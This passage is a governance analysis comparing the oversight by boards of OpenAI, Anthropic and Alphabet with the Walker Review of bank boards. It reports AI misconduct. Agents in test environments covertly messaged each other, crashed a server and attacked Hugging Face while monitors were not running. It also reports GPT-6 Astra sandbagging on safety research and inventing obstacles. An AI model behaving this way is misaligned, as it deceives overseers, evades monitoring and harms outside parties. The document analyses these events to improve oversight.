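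OpenAI and Anthropic have already gone further in one respect than Walker, who refused to give bank directors a legal duty to the public. Both are public benefit corporations, Delaware companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' profits. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety, under conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set when the company restructured in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide about safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

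An OpenAI director who blocks a profitable but dangerous model therefore has a stronger legal position than a British bank director had in 2009. But the duty has hardly been a burden yet. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Public benefit is also harder to measure than profit, so directors can persuade themselves that almost any decision serves it.

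### The chairs

| Company | Chair | Chair's other work | Who elects the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bret Taylor | Co-founder of Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president | An independent trust elects four of seven; the founders have 50.1% of the votes for the rest |
| Alphabet (2025) | John Hennessy | Former president of Stanford University | Shareholders, with most votes held by the two founders |

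None of the three companies appears to publish how many days its chair works. American stock exchanges do not require it, and the British practice of stating a number of days in a letter of appointment is uncommon in the United States.

Anthropic's chair meets Walker's two-thirds commitment because she works for the company full time. But she is also the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an executive herself, so she oversees a strategy that she helps to carry out. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that she sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do that job, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company".

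Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is Anthropic's lead independent director, a post similar to Walker's senior independent director. If Anthropic wanted Walker's kind of chair without changing its leadership, it could attach the two-thirds time commitment to that post. Hastings or a successor would need control of part of the agenda and the right to talk to any employee. Defining the job this way would also address much of Walker's worry about full-time NEDs.

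OpenAI's chair, Taylor, is not an executive, but he also chairs the Foundation, whose board has different duties. A two-thirds time commitment would leave him 75 days a year for a company he co-founded, which is very few. He would also find it hard to promise to put OpenAI first in a crisis, because an incident that made customers afraid of AI agents would probably hit both companies in the same week.

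#### When the staff side with the chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed the board, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety.

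OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out. Its chair until the day he was removed was Greg Brockman, the company's president, so the outside directors had nobody whose main job was to lead them. A non-executive chair working three days a week could have gathered evidence from managers, sounded out investors and found a credible successor, which might have been enough to make the removal last. But much of an AI developer's value lies in a few hundred researchers who can find other work within days, and more preparation would not have taken away their bargaining power. Bank chief executives can seldom threaten to take most of their staff with them if they are removed.

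At Anthropic, the obstacle is how votes are distributed. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its public share sale that November, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

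Even one empty seat can deprive the Trust's directors of a majority. The LessWrong user loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the Trust had filled only three of its four board seats in early October. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and an investor. Under the rules at that time, Dario Amodei broke ties as chief executive, so the Trust's directors could have voted together against him and lost.

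Alphabet has the most conventional chair of the three. Hennessy has held the post since 2018 and has never been an Alphabet executive. But the founders hold most of the votes, so he can only persuade them, not outvote them. He also has to cover search, advertising and cloud computing, so even 150 days a year would leave only a fraction for AI safety.

### Five days for each model

Bank boards could plan Walker's 30 to 36 days around quarterly results and an annual strategy, but AI developers don't release models on that kind of fixed schedule. By early December 2026, Anthropic had made at least seven major releases that year: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 with Mythos 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2. That is about one every seven weeks, counting models launched together as one release.

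The table divides a director's time each year by those seven releases. The last column first subtracts 26 days for ordinary meetings and their papers, the same rough estimate used for a bank.

| Days given in a year | Days per release, if the director did nothing else | Days per release, after ordinary meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| 36 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| 150 (Walker's chair) | 21.4 | 17.7 |

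Some of the meetings would deal with releases, so the true figure for an ordinary director lies between the two columns. Five days is enough to read a safety report properly and question the people who wrote it, but half a day is only enough to read the summary. The gap between the director and the chair is much wider here than in total hours, because fixed commitments take up most of the director's time and little of the chair's.

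The models also change a great deal between annual reviews. The leading models scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A director who learned in spring what these models could not do would have been badly out of date by autumn, although a reasoning score does not measure danger.

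Counting releases also leaves out the months before a release, when some of the worst incidents can happen. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocacy groups that wanted stricter terms for OpenAI's restructuring, gives the dates of the Hugging Face incident. Agents in supposedly separate test environments had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July.

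A director who works 36 days a year, spread evenly, would have worked fewer than two of the 19 days from 27 June to 16 July. No realistic increase in ordinary directors' hours would have meant that one was present at the right moment. The company would have needed a rule that such an event be reported the same day to a named director who had promised to drop other work for it. Walker asked for that promise only from the chair.

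Several of these directors already run companies full time. Walker would not have excluded them, but they have little time to commit to a board. Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee, is chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Adam D'Angelo, David Vélez and Robin Vince all sit on OpenAI's two boards. The Information lists D'Angelo as chief executive of Quora. Vélez and Vince, the two directors who joined in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website.

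### Safety committees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than Walker's board risk committee, which could only advise. It can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman, the chief executive, was a member when the committee began in May 2024, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He later left. Since the restructuring, it has been a committee of the Foundation's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, observes the business's board meetings but is not a member of that board.

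The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not resisted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Robert Weissman, who called the non-profit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony partly answers him, and it is better evidence than most banks have given about their risk committees. The public still does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders cannot judge whether it picked the right ones.

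The committee's weakness is one that Walker tried to fix with "dedicated support". Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, although the 2025 terms require the business to supply people and resources free of charge. The Foundation could afford to hire staff, since its stake is worth nearly $200 billion. Taylor may have explained the apparent lack of staff in the same trial, when he described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the business as the part that "ensures safety". If Taylor, who chairs both boards, sees their roles that way, a part-time committee will depend on whatever the business chooses to tell it.

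Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Under the terms described in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had a year to ensure that two directors, including Kolter, sat only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second, and he also joined the committee. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought the terms were stronger than earlier proposals, but said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

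#### No protected chief risk officer

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release it. The committee can overrule that decision. This arrangement has no equivalent of the protected chief risk officer that Walker recommended.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If the company needed the committee's consent to reorganise that team, the committee would at least know which account was right. OpenAI's head of safety systems also announced his departure a few days before the Hugging Face attack. He may have had ordinary reasons for leaving, but a board should hear them from him directly.

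#### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, in line with Walker's advice to separate risk oversight from audit. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI specialist, but Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, which is closely related work because it also requires judging whether the evidence is good enough to release a risky product.

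Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as five people with no financial stake in the company who choose a growing share of its directors. The Walker Review has no equivalent, but the trust does the job that Walker hoped large shareholders would do at banks. Trustees can replace directors who fail to challenge management, and they lose no money if caution lowers the share price.

Anthropic's trustees also have other jobs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees: the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank; Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis; and Stubbs, who is still on Harvard's faculty. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems fair. These trustees can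 choose good directors, but they could not easily tell those directors whether to release a particular model.

It is also unclear whether the directors themselves would make that decision. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic to refer a dangerous release to the board. Investors may also be able to abolish the Trust. A legal critique described in Fortune (2026) found that a supermajority could do so, but the agreement that would confirm the conditions is not public.

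Alphabet had no separate safety or risk committee in 2025. Its audit and compliance committee oversaw risk along with the accounts, an arrangement Walker thought had overloaded bank audit committees before 2008.

### Who could give independent advice

Walker softened his recommendation on outside advice partly because he doubted there were enough good advisers. That doubt is more serious for AI, because most people who understand frontier models work for a developer, own shares in one, or need a developer's permission to study its models in depth.

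Overseers' ties to the company are often innocent but still awkward. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs had helped his faculty get access to leading models, including Claude. The empty seat on the Trust had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests he was lenient as a trustee, but if trustees can go on to well-paid jobs at the company, the other trustees have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Banning trustees from such jobs for two or three years after they leave would remove most of that incentive.

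Christiano shows how hard it is to find an expert with no ties. He once led safety research at OpenAI and later worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests developers' models. Yet he is not a comfortable choice for the company. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Walker saw independence as a matter of character, and that view fits Christiano better than any test based on past employment.

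Outsiders have also done useful technical work. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit research groups, published their own investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. But they began work after the attack, and such an investigation needs records that only the developer has. An adviser with a standing right to those records could have looked at them in June.

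For some risks, developers could recruit from other fields, as HSBC did for its board committee. Keeping a model inside a test environment is largely a problem of computer security, and many security experts do not depend on AI companies. When OpenAI set up its safety committee, it said it would consult Rob Joyce and John Carlin, two former American officials with security experience. Testing whether a model is hiding what it can do is much more specialised, so a board may have to accept an adviser with some ties to AI companies.

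An AI board could start from Walker's conflict-of-interest rules for pay consultants, but it would have to extend them to cover an adviser's access to the developer's models. If the developer can cut off that access after a critical report, the adviser has something to lose even without a fee. A fixed term of several years, which only the committee could end, would help. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing shows it is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Those evaluators could give a committee a second source of information if they reported to it.

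### What regulators can enforce

British regulators approve a bank's chair and the heads of its main committees, question candidates about how much time they can give the role, and can fine appointees personally. No authority has these powers over AI developers.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to Walker's organisational advice, though it does not mention directors' hours. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to assign oversight of severe risks to named parts of the company and to give the people responsible enough staff, information and computing power. The code suggests a risk or audit committee of the board for the oversight role.

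The code is closer to Walker's July draft than to his final text on outside advice. Signatories have independent evaluators test a model for severe risks unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. A developer that never uses outside evaluators therefore needs a reason. But these evaluators test the model for the company, and the code does not require them to advise the board.

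California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, and to report serious incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A bank chair who could be personally fined and lose their career has considerably more to fear than a developer facing that penalty.

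The law may even have encouraged a weaker promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain compared it with the older Preparedness Framework and found it narrower. For example, the older document commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while the new one says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". Walker made a very similar change between July and November 2009. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so a company has a reason to promise less there and put its more ambitious commitments in a document that nobody enforces.

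The federal government has acted much more forcefully, but its actions have not addressed boards. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 because, as Semafor reported, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. A presidential order that June had set up a supposedly voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

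| | Approves the chair | Board committee for risk or safety | Can stop a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank regulators | Yes | Required at significant banks | Yes |
| EU code and AI Act | No | Suggested | Yes |
| SB 53 | No | Developer describes its own governance | No |
| OpenAI's terms with the attorneys general | No | Required | Through the committee |
| US federal action in 2026 | No | No | Yes, by export controls |

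The terms the attorneys general set for OpenAI are the closest thing to bank supervision of an AI board. OpenAI's leaders must meet the officials regularly and notify them of major changes, and California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But these terms exist only because OpenAI began as a charity and had to get permission to restructure, which Anthropic and Alphabet never needed.

### Proposals for stronger boards

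Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that developers should copy established practice from other industries before inventing their own. An internal audit team checks whether the company's risk controls work and reports to the board rather than to senior managers. Schuett thought it could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. An auditor does not need to be a great AI researcher to check whether monitoring software is running. At OpenAI, such a team might have noticed that, in the Hugging Face incident, the software that monitors models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations".

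Not For Private Gain proposed that the OpenAI Foundation have its own chief executive and staff for oversight. It also proposed that OpenAI's first annual report on its mission give figures for the committee's budget, personnel and access to technology, and explain when the committee delayed a model and how it learned of earlier security failures. These disclosures would be more useful than a number of days for each member. A committee with ten good analysts and 20 days a year from each member would probably notice more than one with no staff and 36 days from each.

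There are good objections to relying on any of this. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and choosing directors and audit staff is a similar gamble. A strong internal team can also make a board complacent, as Walker feared financial experts might. Investors dislike arrangements that shift power from them to the board, and may press for changes if the share price falls.

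The objection about competition is harder to answer. A careful board can delay only its own company's model, and each week of delay may lose it customers to rivals. ABC News quotes Kreps asking whether American developers will "start to rethink some of those guardrails" as Chinese models compete with them. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will not slow development alone.

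Just Security concludes that elected governments should regulate these companies properly and stop depending on their goodwill. Although he had just joined a board committee, Christiano wrote that the world should judge developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". Better boards are compatible with both positions, but they would be a poor reason to postpone regulation, because a board's account of its own diligence is among the hardest things for outsiders to verify.

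### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank's board can set its risk appetite in numbers because banks have decades of records on how many borrowers stop paying. Nobody has comparable records of AI models that escape or help someone build a weapon. The 2008 financial crisis showed that banks' numbers are less precise than they look, but they still give directors something specific to debate and a limit they can tell managers have exceeded.

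OpenAI's substitute is a set of capability levels, and it has struggled to keep them ahead of its models. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated it for 17 months. OpenAI also promises to specify safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before any model reaches that level, but it classed Astra, its next model, as critical in computer attacks without having done so. The company did pause some of Astra's training and testing and announced new safeguards, but a limit does little to constrain managers if they write it after reaching it. A committee could require managers to specify the safeguards first without knowing any computer science.

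#### Nothing like capital

AI developers have no equivalent of bank capital, which absorbs losses whether or not the directors saw them coming. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz, and could compensate a great many victims. But money could not undo the theft of a model, because once outsiders have its weights, the numbers that make it work, the model exists "beyond anyone's power to withdraw", according to Just Security. Plenty of capital can keep a bank reasonably safe even if its board is mediocre, while an AI developer with a mediocre board depends on its engineers being right.

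A developer's board also has an easier task than a bank's in another way, because training a model is more like the drug development that Walker contrasted with banking. Training needs a vast, planned amount of computing, and the company can test the model and offer it to a few customers before selling it to everyone, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. The board could therefore require its approval before each large training run, before staff use a new model internally, and before release. Approval only before release would come too late, as shown by the Hugging Face attack, which came from models still in testing.

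#### Facts that nobody at the company knows

In the Barclays and HSBC scandals, somebody at the bank knew what was wrong, and a chair with enough time and the right contacts might have found out. At an AI developer, the managers themselves may not know what is wrong, so a chair may not be able to find out from them.

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were attacking Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Some of the warning signs had reached employees who did not connect them, which is close to the problem banks have. An independent engineer with access to the test environment could have noticed that monitors were missing and found the agents' messages, much as IBM quickly saw what was wrong at TSB.

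*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report OpenAI published in November 2026, describes how staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they used it for some kinds of safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched programming tasks and changed only their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was supposed to make AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when it was supposed to make AI safer. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. Astra did not say that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed it.

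The difference is six percentage points, more than a third of the model's usual output. OpenAI linked it to the model's ethical doubts about the work and found that the gap grew during one stage of training, but could not identify the exact cause. So if a director had asked in the summer whether OpenAI's safety research was going as well as it could, an honest manager might have said yes. The board papers would have been wrong even though no one had hidden anything from the people who wrote them.

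OpenAI found the error with an experiment, after employees noticed odd behaviour and took it seriously. A director would not find such an error by spending more days reading those papers or by talking privately with the head of safety, but can ask for experiments with a question such as "What would we see if this model were deceiving us, and have we looked?" Asking this takes no great technical knowledge, but someone who has never watched the researchers at work is unlikely to think of it, and someone has to be able to judge the answer.
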